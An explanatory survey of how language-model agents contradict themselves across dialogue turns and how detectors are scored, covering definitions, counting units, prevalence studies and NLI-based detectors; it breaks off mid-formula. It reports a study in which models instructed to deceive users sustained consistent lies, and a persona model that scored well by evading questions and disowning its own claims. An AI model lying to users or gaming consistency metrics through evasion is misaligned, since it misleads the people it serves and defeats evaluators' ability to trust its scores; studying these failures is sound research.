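# Self-contradiction in multi-turn dialogue with language-model agents: detecting it, and scoring detectors when it is rare

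## What counts as a self-contradiction, and how a detector is scored

A self-contradiction in dialogue is a statement that conflicts with something the same speaker said earlier in the conversation. Chatbots built on language models sometimes produce them. A language model composes each reply from the conversation so far and ordinarily keeps no separate record of what it has asserted, so its tenth reply may conflict with its second. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, describe such contradictions as jarring and argue that they make users lose trust in a chatbot. Researchers have built detectors to find them, but a detector must be scored before anyone can rely on it. Scoring can be awkward because often most of the test conversations contain no self-contradictions.

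In an invented exchange, a traveller booking a night crossing through a ferry company's chat assistant asks whether her dog can sleep in the cabin. The assistant replies that dogs may sleep in any cabin on the lower deck. She asks about meal times, then about parking, and the assistant answers each question. Finally, she asks what to pack for the dog. The assistant suggests a thick blanket, saying that every dog has to spend the night in the kennels on the car deck.

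The agent in this exchange is the assistant. An agent is a language model that takes part in a conversation over many turns, whether as an assistant, a persona or a player in a game. A turn is one message by one speaker, so the conversation has eight turns, four of them the agent's. The agent made a commitment in its first reply, which means it asserted something that it has not since withdrawn. Its last reply is a contradiction (or inconsistency), a statement that cannot be true together with the agent's commitments. Neither reply looks odd alone, so only a reader who remembers what the agent said about the cabins will notice that its statement about the kennels contradicts it.

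### Commitments

The notion of a commitment comes from formal theories of dialogue, in which each participant has a public "commitment store". In *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025), which takes the idea from the philosopher Charles Hamblin, an assertion adds its content to the speaker's store and a retraction removes it.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) applies a fuller version to debates between people and language models. Its platform sorts every sentence into one of six moves. Making a claim or giving a reason for one adds a proposition to the speaker's store, conceding a point adds the opponent's proposition, and retracting removes one. Asking for a justification or an opinion adds nothing. The rule on concessions matters for assistants because they agree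 with their users so often. If the traveller had asked "So he can sleep next to me?" and the agent had answered "Yes", the agent would have been as committed to that proposition as if it had stated it in a full sentence.

A sentence about one thing can also commit the speaker to a claim about another. In *VISTA*, a method for checking dialogue claim by claim, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) give the example of a speaker who says they did not know that embroidery is a needlework technique. The remark yields one claim about what the speaker did not know and another that embroidery is a needlework technique. They also keep opinions on record, because a later turn may contradict an opinion as well as a fact.

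Robinson and colleagues treat commitments as propositions that a participant has publicly undertaken, and list beliefs separately. This suits language models, because a reader can establish from the transcript what an agent asserted, and whether it contradicted itself, without deciding whether it believes anything.

### How strict to be

"Cannot be true together" can be read strictly or loosely. In logic, two sentences are contradictory if there is no possible world where both are true. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, find this too narrow for practical use and instead call two sentences contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to be true at once. By this standard, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold the other a boat.

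*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) defines contradiction more broadly, as any two utterances that the same persona would be unlikely to produce. Under this definition, "i'm a lawyer" contradicts "i'm a doctor", and enthusiasm for this weekend's basketball game contradicts a dislike of attending sporting events. Both pairs are logically consistent, since a person can have two professions or make an exception for one game. An annotator using this definition will find more contradictions in the same transcripts than one using the strict logical definition, so two published rates may differ because of their definitions alone. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations with deliberate flaws, also includes a borderline case. One of its example self-contradictions changes a "primary factor" to "one of several factors", although a primary factor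 can be one of several.

The definition used here is close to the strict end, but it applies to what the agent's words mean in the conversation, not to the sentences in isolation. Two examples from *CDCONV* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a collection of Chinese conversations with contradiction labels, show why context matters. In one, a chatbot replies "Dogs, cats" and later says it dislikes cats. These replies conflict because the user had asked which animals it likes. In the other, the bot says it loves rice and then says "I dislike!", which looks like a reversal if the reader doesn't know that the user had just asked about noodles.

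The statements also have to concern the same thing. De Marneffe and colleagues point out that saying a moon of Pluto is about 25 miles across does not contradict saying a moon called Titan is 5,100 kilometres across, because these are different moons. If the ferry agent's kennel rule had applied only to the daytime boat, it would not have contradicted what the agent said about cabins on the night boat.

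The definition also covers a statement that conflicts with several standing commitments together but with none of them individually. For example, an agent might state that dogs travel free, that an adult ticket costs 40 euros, and that one adult with a dog pays 55 euros. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot. Many detectors compare only two statements at a time, so they would miss this contradiction.

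### What a contradiction is not

A revision is an acknowledged change to an earlier statement, and it does not count as a contradiction. An agent that says "I was wrong about the cabins; dogs have to sleep in the kennels" withdraws its earlier claim before making the new one. Philosophers of language treat such withdrawals as part of asserting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports John MacFarlane's rule that a speaker should retract an assertion that turns out not to be true, and Michael Rescorla's view that a speaker under challenge must either defend an assertion or take it back. A detector that penalised revisions would penalise agents for following these norms.

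Some apparent contradictions arise because the user changed a fact. Shil and Samui (2026), who present *SKG-Eval*, an automatic scoring method for long dialogues, describe a user who gives the slogan of a new coffee brand and then asks to replace it with another. The agent's later remarks about the new slogan don't really contradict its remarks about the old one, so the method leaves the superseded fact out of the comparison.

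In *Honest but Wrong*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) discuss a legal assistant that tells a client in good faith that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, then learns that it is 15. They classify past assertions by what the speaker now believes. An assertion is maintained if the speaker still believes it. If the speaker no longer believes it but thinks the listener still finds it credible, it is either retracted or not retracted. Failing to retract breaches what they call persistent honesty, but an assistant that stays silent has not contradicted itself, since the transcript contains only one figure. It does contradict itself if it later writes "15 days" without mentioning the 30, even though 15 is correct.

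Finding a contradiction does not show which statement is false, and an agent can be wrong without contradicting itself. If the ferry company bans dogs altogether, an agent that promises cabin space for a dog in every reply is consistent but wrong. Zheng and colleagues distinguish contradictions inside a conversation from contradictions with outside information such as facts or profiles. But the "contradicted" label that Lewis and colleagues use covers claims that conflict with a reference document as well as claims that conflict with earlier verified ones, so a count of that label is not a count of self-contradictions.

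An agent can change its tone, for example from warm to curt, without contradicting anything it has said. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses "persona drift", the tendency of models to move gradually away from the personality their provider specified, and cites earlier work that found marked drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. In practice, a change of tone can be hard to distinguish from a contradiction. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, mention a simulated patient with depression who turns cheerful after a single exchange. The cheerfulness alone conflicts with no earlier statement, but a patient who had just described months of low mood would contradict that account by saying "I have never felt low".

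That patient also departs from an assigned persona, the character that a designer writes into the agent's instructions before the conversation starts. Welleck and colleagues define conflict with the persona separately from conflict with the agent's own earlier utterances, and Abdulhai and colleagues score the two separately. The two differ because the designer wrote the persona and the agent has not asserted it. If the instructions describe the ferry agent as someone who has never kept a pet, and the agent mentions its spaniel, it has broken character, but it has contradicted itself only if it had already told the traveller that it never kept one.

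"Self-consistency" also names a technique of sampling several answers to one question and taking the majority. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) studies another kind of consistency, the agreement between repeated runs of an agent on the same input. Neither sense applies here, because both compare separate runs, whereas a self-contradiction lies within one conversation.

### Pairs, turns and trials

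A count of contradictions depends on the unit being counted. The smallest unit in common use is a pair of statements by the same agent. The next largest is the turn. Nie and colleagues ask whether the last utterance contradicts anything earlier in the dialogue and, where possible, which earlier utterances it contradicts. The largest unit is the trial, which is one complete conversation.

A contradiction involves at least two statements, but only one turn should be counted as contradictory, so we need a convention for choosing it. Both Nie and colleagues and *RankJudge* count the later turn. This doesn't imply that the later statement is false, as the appeal deadline example shows.

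The contradiction rate depends heavily on the unit counted. The ferry agent's four replies form six pairs, and one pair conflicts, so the rate by pairs is 1 in 6, or 17 per cent. Three of the replies have an earlier reply that they could contradict, and one does, so the rate by replies is 33 per cent. The rate by trials is 100 per cent. Abdulhai and colleagues build their score for consistency with earlier lines from pairs of replies. A judge, meaning a language model prompted to act as the detector, compares each reply with every earlier one and returns 1 for consistent or 0 for inconsistent. Each reply takes the lowest value it received, and the dialogue's score is the average over all replies after the first. A judge that made no mistakes would give the ferry conversation (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.67.

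A detector's false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per pair of turns or per conversation. A consistent conversation with 15 agent turns contains 105 pairs. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of consistent pairs, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in that conversation is 1 − 0.99^105, or about 65 per cent. Either rate is therefore almost uninformative unless its unit is reported.

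Scoring by larger units also hides errors of location. If a detector flags the ferry agent's harmless answer about parking but misses the contradiction about the kennels, it still succeeds when scored by trial, because the conversation does contain a contradiction. Scoring by turn would count two mistakes, a false positive and a false negative.

### The two-by-two table

Once the unit is fixed, each unit has four possible outcomes, because it either contains a contradiction or does not, and the detector either flags it or does not.

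| | Contradiction present | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Detector does not flag it | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The true labels for the columns must come from a source other than the detector, usually human readers. For their validation and test data, Nie and colleagues kept only the contradictory dialogues on which three additional annotators all agreed. This gives clean labels but leaves out the cases that people disagree about.

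Four measures follow from the table, with each abbreviation standing for the number of units in its cell:

- True-positive rate = TP / (TP + FN). This is the share of real contradictions that the detector flags. Other names for it are recall and sensitivity.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN). This is the share of clean units that the detector flags. Specificity is one minus this rate.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). This is the share of flagged units that really contain a contradiction.
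- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN). This is the share of all units that really contain a contradiction, and it does not depend on the detector.

The three measures have different denominators. The true-positive rate uses only the left-hand column and the false-positive rate only the right-hand one, so the true-positive rate is undefined for a set of trials with no contradictions. Precision uses the top row, which includes both columns, so it can change while the true-positive rate stays the same. This happened when de Marneffe and colleagues added a filter to discard sentence pairs that describe different events. Precision on their development data rose from 55.1 to 61.4 per cent while recall stayed at 32.9 per cent, because the filter removed false alarms but found no new contradictions.

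Suppose a team tests a detector on 200 conversations with an agent, counting each conversation as one trial. Careful readers find a contradiction in 10 of the trials and none in the other 190. The detector flags 8 of the 10 trials with a contradiction and 19 of the 190 without one.

| | Contradiction present | No contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 171 | 173 |
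| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The prevalence is 10/200, or 0.05. The detector's true-positive rate is 8/10, or 0.80, and its false-positive rate is 19/190, or 0.10.

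## How often agents contradict themselves, and how questioning changes the rate

The invented test has a prevalence of 5 per cent. Published figures for real agents range from about 1 per cent to more than half. Researchers test different agents, count different units and ask the agents different questions.

### Ordinary conversation

Zheng and colleagues first read 200 conversations between people and two Chinese chatbots of the time, EVA and PLATO. The average conversation had about 30 exchanges (a user message and the bot's reply) and roughly one contradiction, a rate of about one reply in 30, or 3 per cent. Their definition of contradiction is broader than the one used here. Only 54 per cent of the cases conflicted with the dialogue history. Another 16 per cent were replies that conflicted with themselves, such as "No, I only have a daughter" in answer to a question about having children.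 In 18 per cent the bot seemed to speak as the user, and the rest mostly concerned the time of the chat or outside facts. Counting only conflicts with the history lowers the rate to about one reply in 55.

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, collected 400 conversations between students and four English-language chatbots. Paid evaluators marked every bot reply for 16 behaviours, including contradicting something the bot had said earlier. Self-contradictions, contradictions of the user and needless repetitions appeared in about 5 per cent of replies, a loose figure because it describes three behaviours at once. One of the four bots already used Nie and colleagues' contradiction detector to choose the least contradictory of its candidate replies.

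Both studies describe conversations of about 30 turns, but Finch and colleagues count each message as a turn, while Zheng and colleagues count each exchange. The English bots therefore made about 15 replies per conversation and the Chinese bots about 30.

A third early figure comes from Werewolf, a game in which players talk to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. Sato, Ozaki and Yokoyama (2024), in *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent That does not Truly Trust LLMs*, built a player from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models and hand-written rules. They report an average of one contradictory utterance in five games, and suggest that in a long transcript the other players' words influenced the agent more than its own. They do not explain how they counted contradictions, which is hard to do in a game that rewards lying. One of their rules makes a werewolf agent claim to be the "seer",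 a player who can identify werewolves, once the real seer has accused it. If the agent had just called itself an ordinary villager, the rule would produce a tactical contradiction.

### From single replies to whole conversations

Even if an agent rarely contradicts itself in any one reply, contradictions can be common over long conversations. If each reply independently has a 1 per cent chance of containing a contradiction, 26 per cent of 30-reply conversations will contain at least one (1 − 0.99^30 = 0.26). If the chance per reply is one in 30, the figure rises to 64 per cent. Conversely, if the conversations in the invented test had 30 agent replies each, a prevalence of 5 per cent would correspond to a chance of only 0.17 per cent per reply.

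Independence is a strong assumption, because some topics and users lead an agent to contradict itself far more often than others. If nine conversations in ten carry no risk and the tenth carries a 10 per cent risk per reply, the average risk is still 1 per cent per reply, but only about 10 per cent of conversations contain a contradiction, instead of 26 per cent. An evaluator who wants both the per-reply and per-conversation rates therefore has to measure each one directly.

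A survival curve shows when the first contradiction occurs. It plots the share of trials that still have no contradiction after t turns, so it starts at 100 per cent and never rises. The hazard is the chance that a trial with no contradiction so far has one at the next turn. If the hazard is a constant h, the curve is S(t) = (1 − h)^t.

Trials may also end for other reasons, such as the user leaving. The usual method is then the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which takes the share of running trials that get through each turn without a first contradiction and multiplies these shares together. Suppose 200 trials start and 2 have their first contradiction at the fifth turn, which leaves 99 per cent without one. Fifty users then leave, and 2 of the remaining 148 trials have their first contradiction at the sixth turn. The estimate becomes 0.99 × 146/148, or 97.7 per cent. The 50 trials that stopped early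 count in the denominator only for the turns they completed.

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, drew survival curves for language models that narrate interactive stories. They turned 100 film synopses into games. A second model plays a character and tries to disrupt the story, for example by accusing someone before there is any evidence or by rushing ahead to a later scene. Another model, the auditor, keeps a ledger of established facts. It checks each of the narrator's replies for conflicts, and checks again if it finds one. A confirmed conflict ends the run. Otherwise the auditor adds the new facts to the ledger and play continues, for at most 100 turns. Each turn is a player's action and the narrator's reply.

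GPT-5.2 did best of the six models, with 42 per cent of its runs intact after 20 turns. Its hazard must have fallen as the runs went on, because they lasted 33 turns on average. A constant hazard of 4.2 per cent per turn would also leave 42 per cent intact after 20 turns, but the average run would then last only about 23 turns. Perhaps some stories were easier to keep consistent than others, so the easy ones made up more and more of the runs still going.

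Many of these conflicts were not self-contradictions, because the auditor also ends a run if the narrator ignores the player's action or breaks a plot rule fixed in advance. Ma and colleagues call these rules "commitments", although the narrator never asserted them. Conflicts with the fact ledger are the closest to self-contradiction. They occurred in 40 per cent of GPT-5.2's runs and 68 per cent of runs by Qwen3-235B, the worst model on this measure. But the ledger starts with facts from the synopsis, so even these conflicts may not contradict anything the narrator said. The published curves therefore fall faster than curves for self-contradiction alone would.

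Ma and colleagues also ran the games with a cooperative player, using GPT-4o-mini as the narrator. Fact conflicts fell from 2.7 per 100 turns with the hostile player to 1.2 with the cooperative one. The share of runs with a fact conflict hardly changed, from 60 per cent to 56 per cent, but the average run grew from 22 turns to 46. Most runs continue until something goes wrong, so a rate per run doesn't show how long that took.

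### Selected tests and selected trials

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model stands by its earlier replies when the user's last message invites it to abandon them. In one example, an assistant has told a user to connect an e-reader to wifi and then register it. The user later says the device is connected and all that's left is to choose a book. An assistant that agrees contradicts its own instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 45 per cent of these "self-coherence" tests, the best result among six leading models of 2024, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each passed 14 per cent.

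Human editors kept a test only if at least three of the same six models failed it, and every test ends with a message designed to cause the failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 45 per cent therefore doesn't mean that it contradicted itself in 55 per cent of its conversations. The category also has only 50 conversations, and the human-graded percentages are consistent with a total of 44. With so few, the margin of error around a score of 45 per cent is about 15 points in either direction.

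Newer models do much better on the benchmark as a whole, which also tests memory for instructions, memory for personal details and the editing of documents. In March 2026 the best overall score in Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) was 66 per cent, from Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Gupta and Siegel had replaced the judge model and revised about 54 tests, so the scores are not strictly comparable with those of 2024. They singled out self-coherence as one of two categories that remained "stubbornly difficult". A later leaderboard from Scale Labs puts GPT 6.1 Sol at 82 per cent overall. How much of this large gain came from self-coherence cannot be determined from the overall scores.

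*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) scores self-coherence in spoken conversation, using unscripted speech and leaving out contrived hostile prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning had the highest self-coherence score, 54 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which led overall, scored 41 per cent. Pass rates fell from 33 per cent in the shorter conversations to 20 per cent in those with three to five minutes of user speech. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues had found no such trend with the number of turns in text conversations. The spoken tests were again selected for failures, because contributors kept talking until a model went wrong.

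The choice of denominator can also introduce selection, as in a study by Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. They ran 84,540 trials modelled on the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waited or took the smaller reward, which ended the trial. Agents gave in early in 14,025 trials, about one in six. For these trials, the researchers checked whether the reasoning an agent wrote just before giving in contained both statements in favour of waiting and statements in favour of eating. They excluded 245 texts that fitted none of their categories of motive. About 1.25 per cent of the remaining 13,780 contained both kinds of statement.

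That figure is the rate per text in trials that ended early. The roughly 70,500 trials in which the agent held out produced no text, so the rate may not apply to them. Dividing the same contradictions by all 84,540 trials would give 0.2 per cent, but this would assume that every unexamined trial was free of contradictions. Counting only the trials that produced text also distorts comparisons between models. GPT-4o-mini rarely gave in, so its contradiction rate of 0.0 per cent is based on 15 texts, while the 4.6 per cent rate for Mistral's Devstral-Small is based on 1,183.

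The measure also differs from self-contradiction in dialogue because it covers conflicts within a single piece of reasoning and never compares turns. If an agent considers waiting and then decides to eat, its reasoning would contain both kinds of statement, though it may simply have made up its mind. This could help explain why the rate rose from 0.8 per cent among agents that gave in early to 2.8 per cent among those that gave in late, since an agent near the end has more reason to mention the case for waiting.

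### Questions that bring contradictions out

An agent can contradict an earlier commitment only if the conversation returns to that subject. The ferry agent would not have contradicted itself if the traveller hadn't asked what to pack for the dog. Zheng and colleagues measured how much the user's next message affects whether a chatbot contradicts itself. They gave a chatbot an opening message, recorded its reply, and generated a second message by one of several methods. Human annotators judged whether the chatbot's second reply contradicted the earlier conversation.

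| Second message from the user | EVA | PLATO |
|---|---|---|
| A short, uninformative remark | 4% | 3% |
| The opening question in other words | 24% | 21% |
| A question about something the bot said | 31% | 17% |
| A question about something the user said | 31% | 22% |
| The same, reworded as "Do you know ...?" | 62% | 43% |

Asking the same question again in different words produced six or seven times as many contradictions as making a casual remark. The user in these exchanges did not argue or offer false information. The bots were unstable, and a second question on the same subject exposed this.

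The highest rates need more caution. In Zheng and colleagues' example, the user says that chrysanthemums bloom in autumn, and the bot replies that they are beautiful and that autumn is its lucky season. When the user then asks whether the bot knows when they bloom, it says no. The bot has lost track of what the user told it, but it has hardly contradicted anything it asserted itself. The paraphrased questions and the questions about the bot's own words are therefore better evidence about self-contradiction.

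Follow-up questions also raise the rate by adding to the claims that the agent's later answers can contradict. If an agent says it is a professor, the questioner can ask which course it taught, at which university and on what kind of contract, and each answer has to fit all the earlier ones. A question on a new topic adds claims too, but few of them bear on anything the agent has already said.

### Interrogating a persona

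*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automatic interrogation for agents that stand in for people in surveys and simulations. It takes the idea from a declassified CIA report on the Hungarian secret police, whose interrogators asked connected questions about a suspect's life, confronted the suspect with outside facts and had the suspect retell the same events.

The interview begins with ten fixed questions from the World Values Survey, on topics such as year of birth, work and children. A questioner model then writes 40 chained questions, one at a time, based on the answers so far. In Kim and colleagues' example, an agent claims to be a full-time professor at Berkeley, but when later asked whether the post is full-time or part-time, it answers part-time.

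The interrogation also includes web searches. A second model picks out names that can be looked up, along with the claims the agent has made about them. If the agent says it taught a course called CS 161, the questioner searches for the course and asks the agent to confirm that this is the one it meant. Only claims about confirmed names are fact-checked. Finally, the questioner repeats the ten opening questions in the same conversation.

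An evaluator model reads the whole record and produces three scores. The score for internal consistency combines two rates. Let T be the number of questions and t* the position of the first substantive answer:

- Cooperativeness = (number of substantive answers) / T
- Non-contradiction rate = 1 − (number of contradictory answers after t*) / (T − t*)
- Internal consistency = 2 × cooperativeness × non-contradiction rate / (cooperativeness + non-contradiction rate)

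The last formula is the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller of two numbers. External consistency is also a harmonic mean, of coverage and the non-refutation rate. Coverage is the share of turns that contain a checkable claim. The non-refutation rate is the share of confirmed claims that the web evidence does not refute, averaged over turns. Retest consistency is the share of repeated questions that receive the same answer both times. Unlike a refuted claim, an unacknowledged change of answer in the retest is a self-contradiction.

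Kim and colleagues interviewed ten personas from each of eight groups, and also 63 people who answered as themselves. Three of the groups were Character.ai, which is a commercial service, and OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM, which are models with extra training for playing personas. The other five groups all ran on Gemini 3 Flash, each with a different way of describing the persona to the model.

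| Group | Non-contradiction rate | Cooperativeness | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

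Gemini 3 Flash contradicted itself in 2 to 12 per cent of its answers, depending on the persona system around it. A contradiction rate therefore describes the whole agent, including its instructions and memory, not just the underlying model.

The people contradicted themselves in 6 per cent of their answers, or about three times in a 50-question interview. They were describing their own lives, so these cases presumably include slips of memory, loose wording and mistakes by the evaluator model. Five of the eight groups contradicted themselves at a lower rate than the people did. The people scored higher than those groups on internal consistency only because they answered more of the questions.

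The retest should be easy because the first answers are still in the conversation. Most groups came close to the human score or passed it. People scored slightly below perfect because the evaluator marked replies such as "I already answered that" as inconsistent. Character.ai, OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM did much worse, and in one case a year of birth changed from 1999 to 1944. Kim and colleagues then asked the agents the opening questions again in a new conversation, where Consistent LLM matched its earlier answers only 31 per cent of the time. Such mismatches suggest that the agent had no stable account to begin with, although they are not self-contradictions because they occur between conversations.

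### Consistency by evasion

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Consistent LLM to contradict itself less. Its non-contradiction rate of 0.96 is better than the human rate, but its cooperativeness is 0.20. Kim and colleagues found that it often gave irrelevant answers, which seldom contradict anything but still count in the denominator of the non-contradiction rate.

In a 50-question interview, Consistent LLM's cooperativeness of 0.20 means ten substantive answers, and its non-contradiction rate of 0.96 means about two contradictory ones. If both contradictions were in substantive answers, it contradicted itself in 20 per cent of them. The same calculation for the people gives about three contradictions in 43 substantive answers, or 7 per cent. By this rough estimate, Consistent LLM contradicts itself in substantive answers about three times as often as the people do, although its published non-contradiction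 rate is better.

The 20 per cent is an upper estimate, because an irrelevant reply can still contain a claim. OpenCharacter had a contradiction rate of 46 per cent and a cooperativeness of only 0.11, so many of its contradictions were probably in replies that did not address the question.

Web confirmation also gives agents a way to avoid refutation. When the questioner asked Consistent LLM to confirm what it had been talking about, it rejected 69 per cent of the claims taken from its own answers, compared with 18 per cent for the people. Some rejections may be correct, since a search can find the wrong course or town. But rejected claims are excluded from the calculation, and the agent's non-refutation rate was 1.00. Abdulhai and colleagues' training score has the same weakness, since a reply that asserts nothing gets full marks.

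Kim and colleagues address this problem by using the harmonic mean. For rates of 0.96 and 0.20, the ordinary average is 0.58 and the harmonic mean is 0.33. (The published score is 0.31 because they averaged the scores of individual personas.) An agent that answers nothing scores zero, however few contradictions it makes. For ranking agents by a single number, the harmonic mean is clearly safer than the non-contradiction rate alone.

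The harmonic mean is less satisfactory as a measure of contradiction. An agent that answers 80 per cent of questions and contradicts itself in 46 per cent of its replies would score 0.64, the same as an agent that answers 48 per cent of questions and contradicts itself in 2 per cent of its replies. A medical school choosing a simulated patient would want to be able to tell these two agents apart. It also penalises an agent for saying "I don't know" when it doesn't know, or for declining a question that a real person might decline too.

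A more direct remedy would be for the evaluator to calculate the contradiction rate only over replies that assert something, and to report the number of such replies next to the rate. From "two contradictions in ten replies", a reader can tell both that the agent is unreliable and that this finding is based on little evidence. Cooperativeness would still be worth reporting separately.

### Consistent lies

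An agent can also answer every question and avoid contradiction by repeating the same falsehood. Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, instructed several models to mislead the user and keep their false claims consistent throughout. They used 600 questions on trivia, translation and arithmetic. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the same model had answered correctly without the instruction. After each lie, they gave the model an unrelated task to separate the answers, then asked a follow-up question about the original subject.

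With the instruction in its system prompt (the text a developer places before the conversation), GPT-4o lied in response to 309 of the 583 questions it could answer. It lied again in 226 of the follow-ups, and 198 of those second lies (88 per cent) agreed with the first. For OpenAI's o1, 263 of 349 second lies (75 per cent) agreed with the first. These percentages exclude cases in which the model stopped lying, which makes a large difference for some models. Llama 3.3 70B told 543 first lies but only 46 second ones, of which 24 were consistent. It therefore followed 4 per cent of its first lies with a consistent second lie, compared with 64 per cent for GPT-4o.

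Counting contradictions would penalize Llama whenever it returned to the truth without acknowledging the change, and would treat GPT-4o's 198 sustained lies as consistent.

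## Comparing the agent's statements two at a time

The simplest way to look for a contradiction is to check whether two of the agent's statements can both be true. A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two sentences and predicts whether one entails the other, contradicts it or is neutral to it. It should return "contradiction" for the ferry agent's statements about cabins and kennels, and "neutral" for those about cabins and parking.

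### From dialogue to sentence pairs

In 2018, Welleck and colleagues framed contradiction detection in dialogue as an NLI task. They assumed that whenever an agent contradicts itself, two of its utterances conflict on their own, and they excluded relations that take more than two sentences to express. Under this assumption, an NLI model can check a whole conversation by comparing the agent's utterances two at a time.

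Their training set, Dialogue NLI, builds on a collection of chats in which each speaker played a persona described in a few sentences. Crowd workers reduced each of 10,832 persona sentences to a triple such as (I, have pet, dog), and a program attached the same triples to matching lines of dialogue. Simple rules then labeled pairs of sentences. A pair with the same triple is labeled as entailment. A pair is labeled as a contradiction if the relations are opposed, as with liking and disliking cooking, or if the sentences give different values for something that can supposedly have only one, such as a person's profession. Changing a number, for example from three sisters to four, also creates a contradiction.

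These rules produced 310,110 training pairs with little effort, but some of the rules are too crude. Two different professions, for example, need not contradict each other, since a person can have both. Three annotators later labelled every test pair, and Welleck and colleagues made a cleaner test set from the pairs on which at least two annotators agreed with the rule's label. Of the contradictions made by swapping one value for another, 67 per cent passed this check, compared with 88 per cent of those made by changing a number.

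The best model labelled 92 per cent of the cleaner pairs correctly, compared with only 47 per cent for a model trained on image captions, so training on dialogue clearly helped. But nearly all the pairs include a persona sentence, so the 92 per cent mostly measures how well the model detects conflicts with a persona rather than between two things an agent said.

### DECODE and its two detectors

Nie and colleagues collected contradictions between a speaker's utterances in a dataset called DECODE. They gave crowd workers the opening of an existing conversation between two people and asked them to write one or two more messages, so that the last one contradicted something the same speaker had said before. The workers also marked the earlier messages involved in the contradiction. Each worker first had to classify five test dialogues correctly. Nobody could write more than 20 examples, which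 kept a few people's habits from dominating the data.

The workers wrote 17,713 contradictory dialogues, of which 4,121 passed the unanimous check for the validation and test data. Nie and colleagues added an equal number of dialogues without contradictions, matched for length and drawn from the same sources. Half of each set is therefore contradictory, so a detector that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent.

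A second test set contains 764 conversations between people and chatbots. Half of the conversations end with a contradiction by the bot, although some of the people had been told to goad the bots into contradicting themselves.

Nie and colleagues compared two detectors, both built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that they trained further to estimate the probability f that a message contradicts a given text. Let u_n be the last message and u_0 to u_(n−1) the earlier ones:

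- Unstructured score = f([u_0, u_1, ..., u_(n−1)], u_n)
- Structured score = max f(u_i, u_n), taken over all earlier messages u_i by the same speaker

The unstructured detector scores the whole history as one text. The structured detector pairs the last message with each earlier message by the same speaker, scores each pair and keeps the highest score. Either detector flags a contradiction if its score exceeds 0.5. In the ferry conversation, the structured detector would compare the reply about the blanket and kennels with the three earlier replies. If it gave 0.90 for the cabins, 0.02 for the meals and 0.01 for the parking, the final score would be 0.90. A reader can also use the highest-scoring pair to locate the possible contradiction.

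| Test set | Unstructured accuracy | Structured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues written by people | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Human-bot conversations | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Written dialogues with the contradicted messages removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The unstructured detector did better than the structured one on the written dialogues but much worse on the chatbots' own contradictions. The last row of the table helps explain why. Nie and colleagues took written contradictions and deleted the earlier messages they contradicted, so the correct answer was always "no contradiction". The unstructured detector still flagged 66 per cent of these dialogues. It had apparently learned to recognise how people write when asked to contradict themselves, and chatbots do not write that way. The structured detector had the same problem to a lesser degree, flagging 22 per cent.

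Nie and colleagues also ran the structured detector over the chatbots' 8,933 utterances in the original conversations, only 381 of which were contradictory. The detector found 74 per cent of the contradictions, or about 280, but only 24 per cent of its flags were correct, so it also raised about 900 false alarms.

They then used the detector to choose the least contradictory of a chatbot's candidate replies. With one method of generating candidates, the share of the chatbot's replies that the detector flagged fell from 29 to 1 per cent, but the share that human judges found contradictory fell only from 32 to 26 per cent. (Both of the judges' rates are high because half the conversations had been selected for containing a contradiction.) The detector missed contradictions in many of the chosen replies, so its score overstated the improvement.

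These accuracies come from 2020 models and are little evidence of what a current model can do. The structured design hides the other speaker's words from the detector, a weakness that a better model would not fix. If the traveller asks "So he can sleep next to me?" and the agent answers "Yes", the detector has only the word "Yes" to compare with the later statement about kennels.

### A judge in place of the NLI model

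The consistency score that Abdulhai and colleagues built from pairs of replies, which would be 0.67 for the ferry conversation, uses a judge instead of an NLI model. For an agent's replies r_1 to r_T, this line-to-line score is:

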